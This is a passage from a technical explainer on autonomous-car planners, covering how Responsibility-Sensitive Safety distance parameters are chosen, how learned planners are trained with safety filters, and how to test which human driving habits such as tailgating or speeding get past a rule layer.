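| Automated car's braking, *b* | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | The automated car can always brake this hard |
| Front car's braking, *B* | 8 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | No car in front ever brakes harder |
| Response time, ρ | 0.5 s | 0.04 s | Sensing, computing and brakes together take no longer |

Few engineers would believe a response time of 0.04 seconds. They can measure their own car's braking and response time on a test track, but they can't confirm *B* that way because it depends on every other vehicle on the road.

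### Worst-case physics and small regions

One way to choose values is to base them on what is physically possible. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its open-source RSS software, puts the braking of modern cars at up to 12 m/s². With that value for *B*, the required gap in the scene is 30.4 m. If the car in front braked at 12 m/s², a car that kept only 25.7 m and braked at 4 m/s² would hit it at about 22 km/h.

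Even 12 m/s² may not be a true maximum. Koopman and colleagues point out that owners fit better brakes and tyres, and that low tyre pressure and the strength of the driver's leg also affect braking. The two cars may also have different grip on the same stretch of road. In snow, the car in front might brake on a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

They calculated the required gap at 25 m/s (90 km/h) for different combinations of braking ability, expressed as fractions of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²). Each figure is for the worst case within its range.

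| Front car's hardest braking | Rear car brakes at 0.05–0.1 *g* | Rear car brakes at 0.4–0.5 *g* | Rear car brakes at 0.6–1.0 *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 *g* | 663.5 m | 38.4 m | 8.8 m |
| 0.7–1.0 *g* | 695.3 m | 70.3 m | 40.5 m |
| Above 1 *g* | 727.2 m | 102.2 m | 72.4 m |

The figures in the bottom row match a front car that stops instantly. In the middle row, raising the rear car's minimum braking from 0.4 to 0.6 *g* (about 4 to 6 m/s²) shortens the gap by 30 m.

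With a range this wide, a designer might settle for a value that is only probably the worst, which Koopman and colleagues say "simply buries the problem". They propose dividing a vehicle's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to drive) into many small regions, such as a fairly flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph or a steep road with patches of ice. Each region has strict limits on quantities such as grip and slope, and engineers prove a safe distance for the worst case within those limits. The car switches regions as conditions change. It might switch to a more cautious one before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has detected no ice. It might also test its brakes occasionally to check that they still perform as assumed.

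The proof then covers driving within a region, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right one. Koopman and colleagues concede that this could look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", which is close to the relocation claim, but they answer that it separates what engineers can prove from what the car has to estimate. If the region for dry roads assumes 6 m/s² and the region for wet roads assumes 4 m/s², a car that fails to notice rain will keep 15 m where it needs 25.7 m. That error is still dangerous, but engineers can measure how often the car misjudges the road. In *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Wu and colleagues likewise argue that fixed settings can make a car either unsafe or inefficient, and they adapt the settings to the scene and to the risk of perception errors.

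### Standards and their missing numbers

IEEE, the engineering association, published Standard 2846 in 2022. According to *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023), the standard defines the minimum set of assumptions that an automated vehicle must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. For a car driving behind another, the only assumption in the set is a limit on how hard the vehicle in front may brake, and the designer has to supply the number. The assumptions do not cover the automated car's own braking, so the change from 4 to 6 m/s² falls outside them.

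Lin and colleagues name the China ITS Industry Alliance as another organisation working to standardise RSS. Arizona Commerce Authority's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes a project in which a public-private institute in Arizona plans to choose values for safety measures from recordings of ordinary American driving. The 2018 Mobileye paper similarly suggests that crowd-sourced data on how people behave on each road could help regulators write the rules for that road. Officially approved values could therefore still reflect human driving habits.

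There are no official values, so engineers must choose their own starting points. Intel describes its values as suggestions, open to discussion and regulation. Its default braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s² come from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. With its other defaults, a one-second response time and acceleration of 3.5 m/s², they require a gap of 45.5 m in the car-following scene. Intel compares such distances with the German custom of keeping a gap in metres equal to half the speedometer reading, which would be 27 m here, and concludes that the parameters may need adjusting "to allow reasonable driving".

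One of Intel's suggested adjustments is to forbid the car from accelerating beyond the speed limit. A car already travelling at the limit then can't speed up during its response time, so the required gap falls to 29 m. The rule stays sound because the planner can enforce this restriction on itself, without relying on custom.

The sideways values have a weaker basis. When two cars 2 m wide drive side by side, centred in lanes 3 m wide, each has half a metre between its side and the lane line. Intel assumes that a human driver takes two seconds to respond. In that time, a sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² moves a car 0.4 m, and stopping the drift at 0.8 m/s² takes another 0.1 m, which uses up exactly half a metre. Intel acknowledges that cars can accelerate sideways much harder than 0.2 m/s², but it chose this value because a higher one would forbid cars to drive side by side.

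### Fitting the values to human driving

Engineers can also choose values that fit recorded driving, which lets driving habits directly affect the rules. Suppose an engineer wants the rule to accept at least 95% of the gaps in the earlier three-gap example, where 70% of the drivers kept 15 m. The rule must then accept 15 m, so if the engineer adjusts only *b*, the fitted value is about 6 m/s². If the same drivers had kept 12 m, it would be about 7 m/s², even with identical brakes. The fitted value of *b* therefore depends on how closely people follow, but *b* is supposed to describe the car's braking ability.

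Fitting *B* to recorded driving can make the safe distance too short even if nobody tailgates. Certad and colleagues took their values from nearly three hours of drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen, with 1,124 vehicles and a speed limit of 50 km/h. For each quantity, they used the most extreme value observed. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was 2.01 m/s². With that value for *B* and a *b* of 4 m/s², the original RSS formula gives a safe distance of zero in the car-following scene. The correction by Koopman and colleagues for cars with better brakes raises it to 1.5 m.

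A 1.5 m gap at 54 km/h is unacceptable. The recordings contain no emergency stops, but a true rate of nearly one in a hundred could still produce none in 328 cases. Ordinary traffic is a poor source of braking limits because emergency stops, like accidents, are rare and therefore hard to learn from.

Some teams have tried to include more dangerous moments. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) calibrated RSS on 200 cut-ins from the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study, all with a time to collision below three seconds. Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021), in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, used recordings from Los Angeles and checked safe and safety-critical driving against each other to avoid needing a large collection of crashes. These methods are better suited to finding limits than averaging calm traffic, but they still rely on human driving as evidence of what counts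 as safe.

Others have used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. According to Lin and colleagues, teams led by Naumann and Königshof chose RSS distances from these data. *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways* (Königshof, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to overtaking. Lin and colleagues describe the aim as allowing thorough safety checks without impeding traffic. Those two goals are compatible only if the recorded traffic already keeps a safe distance.

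*SafeCast* (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) infers the values automatically. It predicts where other vehicles will go, using RSS distances as one input. It estimates acceleration and braking limits from the vehicles' past movements, but keeps the reaction time fixed, at 0.8 seconds on highways. Liao and colleagues say this makes the model more realistic and less overcautious, and that it reflects differences in risk tolerance. On the highD dataset, the complete model's typical error five seconds ahead was 0.79 m, compared with 1.01 m for the best earlier model they tested against.

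Inferring these values from observed driving is sensible for prediction, because a forecast of a tailgater's behavior should include the tailgating. Copying the inferred values into a rule layer would be dangerous, because values that describe how people drive would then limit what the automated car may do.

### How often people break the distance

The extent of the problem depends on how many drivers keep a safe distance. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) turns German traffic law into logical formulas and tests them on recorded traffic. The law requires enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes, but it does not specify how hard either vehicle can brake. With a reaction time of one second, drivers in the German recordings were too close about 8% of the time, and about one lane change in four violated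 the safe distance.

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed 14.3 million data points from Waymo's recordings and found that just over half of drivers followed its safety-distance rule strictly. Most of the others broke it only slightly, and some apparent violations were errors in the recorded positions. The two results are not directly comparable because one counts time and the other counts drivers. Also, neither rule necessarily matches RSS with the values used here. Still, both results suggest that violations are common enough to affect a fitted parameter, especially one fitted to lane changes.

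A high violation rate can mean that drivers are unsafe or that the rule is too strict, and researchers using the Shanghai recordings have taken both views. *Impact of Cell Phone Use on Driving Risk* classifies any gap below the RSS distance as unsafe and uses that classification to measure how phones affect drivers. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025) calls the RSS distance overly conservative and shortens it. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) writes that human drivers often follow too closely, but also that engineers can tune the parameters to "societal expectations" wherever the car is deployed. If most people in a city follow too closely, those expectations are likely to accept gaps that are too short.

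### The cost of ignoring human driving

Values chosen without regard to human traffic can also cause problems. Weast, who worked at Intel, considers a car that assumes every vehicle ahead can brake as hard as a race car. It would keep extremely long gaps, slow traffic and annoy other drivers.

Long gaps also attract cut-ins. A driver who accepts 15 m in front and 15 m behind needs 34.5 m to fit a 4.5 m car between two others, so that driver would fit into Intel's default gap of 45.5 m but not into a gap of 25.7 m. After the cut-in, the automated car is between 15 and 26 m behind the new vehicle and must brake to restore the 45.5 m gap, which lets the next driver cut in. A rule that requires a longer gap may therefore leave the car at a short distance more often.

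This is a good reason to measure human driving, but not to fit the braking values to it. Engineers can set *b* from tests of their own car and *B* from physics or regulation, then use the recordings to estimate how often other drivers will cut in. If drivers would cut in too often, engineers can look for a shorter gap that is still sound.

The Shanghai researchers' modification attempts this. According to Lin and colleagues, it replaces the car's maximum acceleration in the formula with its most recent acceleration and adds a small standstill gap. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) reports a test of RSS and a modified version on 6,146 recorded scenes, 223 of them safety-critical. In the car-following scene, the most recent acceleration is zero at a steady speed, which shortens the required gap from 25.7 m to 21.6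 m before the standstill gap is added. Intel considered a similar change but rejected it because the car could accelerate unintentionally, for instance down a slope, and if the formula became law, the required distance would apply even then.

A faster response also shortens the required gap. If engineers cut the response time from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds and can show that the car always responds that quickly, the gap falls to 18.6 m with *b* still at 4 m/s².

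## Training the learned part with or without the rule layer

After setting the rules and their parameters, engineers have to decide whether to train the learned part with the rule layer or add the layer only when the car is on the road. The choice affects how often the rule layer intervenes and how well the car would drive if the layer failed. It has much less effect on the following distance.

Most research on this question uses reinforcement learning. A style cost with its sign reversed can serve as the reward.

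### Four ways to train

Suppose the rules require a 25 m gap and the learned part proposes 15 m.

| Training method | What happens during training | What the learned part learns |
|---|---|---|
| Train freely, add the rules at deployment | The car closes up to 15 m and collects the reward for it | 15 m is the best gap |
| Keep the filter active | The filter holds the car at 25 m | Proposing 15 m and proposing 25 m have the same result |
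| Keep the filter active and penalise interventions | The filter holds the car at 25 m and the reward drops | Proposing 25 m is better than proposing 15 m |
| Build the constraint into the learning update | The update leaves out the 15 m option when it estimates future reward | 25 m is the best gap available |

Training without the rule layer is the simplest method, and engineers can change the rules later without retraining. However, the learned part may plan for a reward that the rules prevent it from reaching. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small decision tree. The first branch leads through a forbidden state to a reward of 3, or around that state to a reward of 1. The second branch leads to a reward of 2. A program trained without the rule takes the first branch to reach the reward of 3. When the rule then blocks the forbidden state,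 the program can only get 1.

Their solution changes Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates *Q*, the total future reward of each action in each state. After every step, the program moves its estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is an action available there and γ discounts later rewards. Kalweit and colleagues take the maximum only over the actions that the rules permit in *s*′. The value of the blocked branch then falls from 3 to 1, and the program takes the branch worth 2.

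They also tested the method on lane changes in simulated motorway traffic, with rules about safety, keeping right and the number of lane changes. When they applied the rules only after training, the car never changed lanes in any training run. With the constrained update, the car obeyed all the rules at every step and drove fast. A separate controller kept the distance to the car ahead, so the experiment does not test following distance.

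### Why the car drives at the edge of the envelope

Steady following has no fork of this kind, so all four methods should lead to the same gap if training succeeds. If the rules remove the 15 m option from the three-gap example, the car chooses 25 m, the nearest permitted gap. The style cost of 25 m is still 1.61 lower than that of 35 m, so the learned preference for closeness is unchanged.

The same thing happens with any convex cost whose single lowest point is outside the envelope. If the best permitted trajectory were inside the envelope, away from its edge, small changes in every direction would be allowed and none would lower the cost, so the trajectory would be a local minimum. But any local minimum of a convex function is also its overall minimum, which here is outside the envelope. The best permitted trajectory must therefore lie on the edge.

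A cost with a second dip can behave differently. If some drivers follow at 15 m and others at 35 m, with few in between, a flexible cost may be lower at 35 m than at 25 m. The car would then settle at 35 m if the rules forbid 15 m. A neural network such as DriveIRL's can learn a cost of this shape, but only if the demonstrations include both following distances.

When the preferred gap is shorter than the rules allow, the car normally follows at the rules' minimum, so any error in that minimum affects it whenever it follows another vehicle. The RSS distance of 25.7 m, for instance, assumes that the car can brake at 4 m/s². If worn brakes manage only 3.5 m/s², the safe distance is about 30.3 m. A car that learned from tailgaters still follows at 25.7 m, and hits the car in front at about 20 km/h if that car brakes as hard as the rule assumes. A car that learned to prefer 35 m is safe in steady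 following and runs this risk only in unusual moments, such as after a cut-in.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much more model errors matter when a robot operates close to its safety filter's limits. They trained simulated robots under barrier filters that used learned models of the robots' motion, with a margin to allow for errors in the model. The drones came close to the filter's limits in at most 3% of time steps, while two running robots with a speed limit were close to it in 69% and 99% of steps. Near the limits, the margin was large enough about equally often, in 92% to 96% of steps for the drones and 95% to 97% for the runners. Yet the barrier condition failed in at most 0.1% of the drones' steps, compared with 1.9% and 4.8% of the runners' steps. Like the runners, a car that learned from tailgaters would spend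 much of its time near the limits, so model errors would matter more for it.

A learned preference for driving at the limit of what the rules allow need not come from human drivers. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) trained driving policies to make progress along their routes. They then replaced 1,264 human-driven vehicles in recordings of a German roundabout with simulated vehicles controlled by these policies and a filter. The human drivers were as likely as not to enter ahead of a circulating vehicle that was 3.89 seconds away, compared with 1.39 seconds for the trained policies. The policies entered whenever the filter allowed it, even if the circulating vehicle had to brake, because the filter had no right-of-way rule and the reward did not require the human drivers' greater caution. The median travel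 time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds without a collision, but the ride was about four times as jerky.

### What a filter hides during training

In the car-following scene, the barrier condition requires braking at 3.75 m/s² or harder after the cut-in. The filter brakes at 3.75 m/s² whether the learned part proposes holding its speed or accelerating at 2 m/s² towards the car in front. The next state and the reward are the same in both cases, so the training data don't show that accelerating is the worse proposal. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

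A learned part trained this way can come to depend on the filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal across a flat area with obstacles, then tested each version in 1,000 random layouts. The table gives the share of layouts in which the robot reached the goal.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter and no barrier-based reward | – | 51.4% |
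| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier-based reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and barrier-based reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Without its filter, the robot from the filter-only training did worse than one that had never had a filter, probably because the unfiltered robot had crashed in training and lost reward for it. In a car, dependence on the filter would matter when the rule layer receives bad data. If a sensor fault makes a 15 m gap look like 40 m, the filter passes whatever the learned part proposes. A style cost fitted to recordings offers little more protection, because the recordings contain hardly any collisions.

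Action aliasing can also stop learning altogether. When Kushwaha and Biron trained a program to balance a pole on a moving cart, it never learned the task in 4 of 10 runs. In a stalled run, the filter turned 55% of the range of possible commands into the same command. The program's estimates of the commands' value differed by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run, so it had no indication of which way to adjust its commands.

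### Penalising interventions

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes a command:

penalty = w‖u − u_safe‖²

Here *u* is the proposed command, *u*_safe is the command the filter applies and *w* is a weight. With an illustrative *w* of 0.1, the penalty after the cut-in is 3.3 for accelerating at 2 m/s², 1.4 for holding speed and 0.06 for braking at 3 m/s². Because braking gets the smallest penalty, training now pushes the learned part to brake by itself.

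All four stalled pole-balancing runs recovered with a penalty weight of 0.3. A weight of 1 was less reliable, and one run recovered only partially. In the robot experiment by Yang and colleagues, the barrier-based reward, which included this kind of penalty, raised the success rate without the filter from 38.7% to 92.7%.

Xu and colleagues obtained a similar result with simulated road vehicles. They took ten policies that often crashed and continued training them with an active filter and an intervention penalty. The policies had no collisions during this additional training, and with the filter then switched off, they had 0.04 collisions per km, down from 0.89. Additional training with an ordinary time-to-collision penalty and no filter reduced the rate only to 0.59, and the vehicles collided 2.29 times per km during that training. The intervention penalty also meant that the filter, when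 on, changed 6.1% of commands instead of 13.7%.

Engineers can also turn the barrier condition into a reward and train without a filter. In *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026), Xu and Alrifaee did this for small simulated vehicles at an intersection and calculated how much a filter would have corrected the resulting policies. Their correction measure was 1.3% for the best policy trained with the barrier reward, 1.9% for the best trained with a time-to-collision reward, and 10.0% for the best trained with a distance-based reward.

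The penalty need not lengthen the gap, because it is zero at both 25 m and 35 m, and the style cost is still lower at 25 m. In the ideal case, the penalty changes the proposal from 15 m to 25 m, but the car drives exactly as before because the filter was already holding it at 25 m. A learned part that makes small errors might leave a little extra room to avoid the penalty. But interventions can become rare while the learned part still prefers to follow closely, so a low intervention count does not show that the inherited habit has gone.

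These results also don't justify removing the filter from a car. Yang and colleagues removed it from a humanoid robot, partly because noisy sensors make a filter hard to run, and the robot walked around obstacles and climbed stairs. On a road, 0.04 collisions per km would mean one every 25 km. The learned caution may also fail to carry over to new places. The policies that Xu and colleagues trained with a barrier-based reward had 0.05 collisions per km on the training map and 0.59 on a new map. Cao and Borrelli explain that the guarantee applies to the filtered action and the policy does not inherit it, so the filter has to stay.

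### Filtering in the environment or in the policy

Engineers can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the learning program sends a proposal and observes the result. Alternatively, they can build the filter into the policy as a final layer, which lets the program calculate how changing its proposal would change the filtered command.

Markgraf and colleagues compared the two approaches for filters that replace an unsafe command with the closest safe one, assuming the safe commands form a convex set. They prove the best achievable reward is the same for both. For some algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution, even the individual training updates are identical.

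The two approaches differ when the policy always gives the same output in the same state. With the filter in the environment, action aliasing flattens the program's estimate of how valuable each command is, but errors in that estimate can leave enough of a slope for learning to continue. With the filter in the policy, the calculation itself removes any signal pointing straight towards the safe set, however good the estimate is. In the experiments, aliasing did more harm with the filter in the policy, but with suitable penalties that version matched or outperformed the other in a range of tasks.

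For a layered planner, it is easier to treat the rule layer as part of the environment during training. This leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, and it works even if the rule layer switches abruptly to a fallback trajectory, because training does not require a gradient through that layer.

### A proof that filtering costs no performance

Engineers have often assumed that a filter limits how good the learned part can become. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not, under four main conditions:

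- A perfect filter exists. It changes a command only if that command could take the vehicle out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever.
- Every training run starts inside that set.
- The reward and the way the world responds to each command do not change over time.
- The same filter stays active after training.

The main step of the proof is that a perfect filter can output every safe command and no others, because it turns every proposal into a safe command and leaves safe commands unchanged. Choosing the best proposal therefore yields as much reward as choosing the best safe command directly. This holds in every state, so the highest total reward is also the same either way.

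The theorem covers the final result of training but not how long training takes. Oh and colleagues tested it on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks and five training runs per method. With a filter that always kept a backup manoeuvre available, the robot had no safety violations in training, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of two methods without a filter. *FAITH* (2026) later described a system that also trains through its filter, with no safety term in the reward. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the policy also trains with the filter it will later use and learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

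"Performance" in this theorem means reward. If the reward is based on a driving style learned from tailgaters, a car that loses no performance follows as closely as the filter allows. The theorem supports the containment claim, because the car never leaves the safe set, and the relocation claim, because the filter's limit determines the gap. Oh and colleagues recommend training with the most permissive filter available. That is good advice when the reward describes what people want from the car, but when the reward includes an inherited habit of tailgating, a more permissive filter shortens the normal gap.

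### Perfect filters and known models on the road

Roads do not meet the conditions of the proof. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method for computing the perfect filter becomes impractical beyond six continuous state variables. One car following another in a lane needs only three (the gap and two speeds), but a junction with several cars needs far more. Oh and colleagues used neural networks to approximate the perfect filter, and one of the resulting filters allowed some violations.

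The largest safe set also depends on what other drivers might do. If a car is hemmed in on a busy highway by others that may swerve at any moment, the set is empty and the theorem does not apply. Somebody has to assume limits on other drivers' behaviour, as when choosing *B*, and the filter can be perfect only relative to those limits. Conditions can also change, as when roads get wet or drivers learn to cut in ahead of cautious cars.

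The roundabout result depended on especially favourable assumptions. Every vehicle cooperated and broadcast its position and route without delay, and there were no pedestrians or cyclists. An entry gap of 1.39 seconds may be safe under those conditions, but a human driver on the roundabout would not have received the broadcasts.

A filter also needs an accurate model of the vehicle, and that model can be less accurate for the driving that a retrained learned part produces. Kushwaha and Biron set their filters' margins to cover 95% of the model's errors on data from one policy. On newly trained policies, the same margins typically covered only 31% of the errors in one drone task, and as little as 3% in the worst drone case. The original data contained so little variation that the model had the effect of one of the four motors backwards. When the researchers randomly varied the commands during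 data collection, typical coverage on the drones rose to between 88% and 96%. Engineers who fit a braking model to smooth human driving could have the same problem, because the recordings would contain few hard stops.

This weakens the best argument for containment, that engineers need not repeat the safety proof after retraining. The argument still holds for the RSS formula if track tests support the braking values, but it fails for a filter whose learned model is accurate only for the previous planner's driving.

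Even a good model of a vehicle can be inaccurate on a particular day. When the researchers made the simulated drones 5% heavier, the drones broke a protected limit in every episode of the two three-dimensional tasks. Replacing the learned model with the simulator's physical model of the standard drone did not help. The drones could vary their thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the added weight used up half their reserve. A car on a dry road has much more braking in reserve, but on ice it may have very little.

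Kushwaha and Biron test the trained policy and its filter together. If at most 8 of 300 fresh test episodes are unsafe, they can state with 95% confidence that the true share of unsafe episodes is no more than 5%. This requires no assumption about the model, but any change to the learned part invalidates the result. A 5% limit is far too weak for driving, and a much stricter limit would require the enormous test distances that the rule layer was supposed to make unnecessary.

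## Testing which human habits pass through the rules

Most bad driving habits rarely cause a crash, so a planner can have a good collision record and still tailgate or roll through stop signs. Engineers have to test for each habit separately to find out which ones get past the rule layer.

### A habit audit

For each habit, engineers can take five steps:

1. Measure how often it occurs in the demonstrations.
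2. Find the rule that should block it and write down the threshold.
3. Work out the most extreme form of the habit that the rule still permits.
4. Simulate an emergency while the car is driving that way.
5. Run the complete planner in ordinary traffic and count how often it drives that way.

For each of six common driving habits, the table below lists the rules that apply, their thresholds and what they still allow. It assumes a rule layer with the RSS distances from the car-following scene, the junction conditions of Wang and colleagues, and the stop-sign, red-light and drivable-surface checks from *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021). Speeds are 15 m/s unless stated otherwise.

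| Result | Habit | Rule and threshold | What stays permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | Rolling through stop signs | Speed must reach zero before the line | A stop that lasts a fraction of a second |
| Partly caught | Failing to yield at crossings | Wait, unless the other road user can stop gently or the car will be clear first | Making a driver with priority brake gently |
| Partly caught | Close following | Gap of at least 25.7 m | Following at 25.7 m on every trip |
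| Partly caught | Late merging | At least 38 m ahead of the car behind, if its driver needs one second to respond | Passing the whole queue, then merging into a long gap |
| Partly caught | Passing cyclists closely | Sideways margin μ plus 6 cm, if both hold their line | Passing at 26 cm, if μ is 20 cm |
| Untouched | Speeding with traffic | None | 20 m/s in a 15 m/s zone, with a gap of 40.4 m |

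The rules fully block only the rolling stop, for which traffic law sets an exact threshold. Most other results depend on values that somebody chose. The rules would not affect close following if they assumed a braking rate of 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². Without the stop-sign check, they would also allow rolling stops at empty junctions. The cyclist rule is weak because its values for sideways movement suit cars that hold their lanes, but a cyclist may swerve round a pothole. An engineer who wants the car to leave cyclists 1.5 m has to write that as a separate rule.

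Speeding is the easiest of the six to block, because a cap at the posted limit would do it. Suppose that, in a simulation, the limit is 15 m/s and a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead of a car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 8 m/s². At the limit, the car stops in 21.6 m. At 20 m/s, it hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h, even if it was keeping the correct distance from the vehicle in front. Engineers may still hesitate to add the cap, since a car that keeps to the limit in faster traffic holds people up. But if they set the cap at the speed of the surrounding traffic, the rule will allow the speeding it was meant to block.

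### SafetyNet with and without its rules

Vitelli and colleagues, who worked at Toyota's Woven Planet, measured the effect of a rule layer by running the same learned planner with and without one. They recorded 380 hours of city driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, cut the recordings into 25-second scenes, and used 300 hours for training and 80 for testing. A neural network learned to copy the drivers' paths, with a penalty for jerk and sharp curvature. A fallback layer then checked each planned trajectory in three ways:

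- **Feasibility:** Jerk, acceleration and curvature must stay within limits, some of which the team set for comfort.
- **Legality:** The car must not run a stop sign or red light, violate right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- **Collision risk:** The car must not overlap with the predicted position of another road user or break limits on distance, time to collision and time headway (the time the car needs to cover the gap ahead).

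If a trajectory failed any check, the car drove the most similar alternative that passed. The alternatives followed the lane and held a speed, kept a distance or made an emergency stop.

The test ran in closed loop. Other road users kept to their recorded paths but could slow down to avoid a collision. Vitelli and colleagues counted events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Definition | Without fallback | With fallback | Change |
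|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Less than 5 cm from a road user, an obstacle or the road boundary | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close call | No collision, but less than 25 cm from a road user, time to collision under 1.5 s or headway under 1 s | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Discomfort braking | Jerk below −5 m/s³ | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passiveness | Over 5 m/s slower than the recorded driver, and behind that driver's position | 213.9 | 277.0 | +30% |

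The car never left its route in either version. If the 80 test hours averaged 15 mph, collisions fell from about 110 to five or six. With so few collisions left, the exact percentage is uncertain, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

This is good evidence for the containment claim when it comes to the learned part's mistakes, but much weaker evidence about inherited habits, because most of the prevented collisions can't have come from the drivers' habits. Without the fallback layer, the planner had a collision every 11 miles. Human drivers in San Francisco crash about once every 15,400 miles, and even allowing for the broad definition of a collision here, the expert drivers were plainly not hitting something every 11 miles.

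When Vitelli and colleagues examined the failures by hand, they found errors in the model. The network cut corners too closely. It also treated large vehicles as if they were ordinary size, and in one example its planned path hit a bus. Near traffic lights, it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic. They traced this to the artificial shifts in the car's position that they, like DriveIRL's team, used in training, although it looks like a human habit. Of the main reasons for a fallback, only leaving too short a gap to another road user seems like it could be an inherited habit.

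### Why close calls fell by only 40%

Part of the difference between collisions and close calls comes from how the team counted them. A close call is an event without a collision, so when the fallback layer stops the car 20 cm short of a bus that it would otherwise have hit, the count has one fewer collision and one more close call. If this happened with one in five of the prevented collisions, it would add about 17 close calls per 1,000 miles, and the original close calls would have fallen by 63% rather than 40%.

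The limits in the checks probably matter too. Vitelli and colleagues give the thresholds for counting a close call, but not those at which the fallback layer rejects a trajectory. If the layer accepted a headway of 0.8 seconds, for example, a planner that had learned to follow at 0.9 seconds would pass every check and still produce close calls. Some close calls also happen because another driver cuts in and leaves a headway under one second.

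The published total combines all three kinds of close call, so readers can't tell from it how many of the remaining 45 involved tailgating. In the car-following scene, a 15 m gap at 15 m/s is a headway of exactly one second, which falls just outside the definition. The event counts also have no category for speeding or for rolling through a stop sign without a near miss, so a planner could do either throughout the test without affecting its results.

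### Over-caution and the lane boundary

The fallback layer made the car more hesitant. Even without it, the planner was often passive, which Vitelli and colleagues attribute to causal confusion, in which a network learns from a misleading cue, such as staying still because the car was still a moment ago. They regard the further 30% increase in passivity as a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions and close calls, though they also want to make the layer less conservative. Their simulation could not fully measure the risks of this passivity because the simulated drivers behind the car braked when necessary, which a distracted human driver might not do.

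The fall in discomfort braking is more surprising, since interventions often feel abrupt. The layer probably rejected jerky plans as well as unsafe ones, and so corrected the learned style along with the safety errors.

On more than 150 miles of public roads in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers on board, the fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The learned planner handled merges, pedestrians and parked cars without it. The trial was too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, because at that rate a 150-mile drive would have no collisions about half the time. The 7.9% would be more useful for a habit audit if the team had broken it down by cause. Correcting a cut corner and preventing tailgating both count as fallback time, but only the tailgating suggests a habit inherited from human drivers.

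Some failures got past every check. In one simulated scene, the learned planner drove close to the centre line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could not keep a comfortable sideways distance. Each plan had passed on its own because the layer had no limit on how close the car could come to a lane boundary and the prediction showed no conflict. The layer also did not fully allow for errors in predicting other drivers. Driving close to the centre line therefore belongs in the audit as a seventh habit that the rules leave untouched, whether or not the network learned it from people.

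Behaviour that no rule covers depends on what the planner has learned. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) describes a planner trained on more than 100,000 miles of San Francisco driving. Its training combined imitation with a reward that covered only collisions and leaving the road, so the planner learned to obey traffic law from imitation alone. The researchers sorted by cause 40 of its failures and 40 from a planner trained only by imitation.

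| Cause of failure | Imitation only | Imitation and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping an object at the side | 16 | 8 |
| Leaving the road | 8 | 2 |
| Driving into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Straying into another lane or merging badly | 0 | 7 |
| Running a red light | 2 | 1 |
| Simulated vehicle hits the car after it departs from the recording | 6 | 15 |

The reward did not cover lanes, and lane errors rose from none to seven. These numbers are small, and the planner with the reward failed less often overall. The count includes lane errors and red-light violations only when they led to a collision, so a planner that regularly broke the law without hitting anything would not show up in it.

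### Adding a known habit

A stronger test changes one habit in the demonstrations and keeps everything else the same:

1. Prepare two sets of demonstrations that differ only in the habit.
2. Train the planner on each set, several times over, because two training runs on identical data can also give different results.
3. Run every version through the same scenarios, with the rules off and then on.
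4. Compare how much of the difference in behaviour remains when the rules are on.

In the car-following scene, one set of drivers could follow at 30 m and the other at 15 m. If training succeeds, the planners should settle at these gaps:

| Rule layer | Trained on 30 m | Trained on 15 m | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 30 m | 15 m | 15 m |
| On, assuming the car brakes at 4 m/s² | 30 m | 25.7 m | 4.3 m |
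| On, assuming the car brakes at 6 m/s² | 30 m | 15 m | 15 m |

With the lower braking value, the rules remove 71% of the habit. With the higher one they remove none of it.

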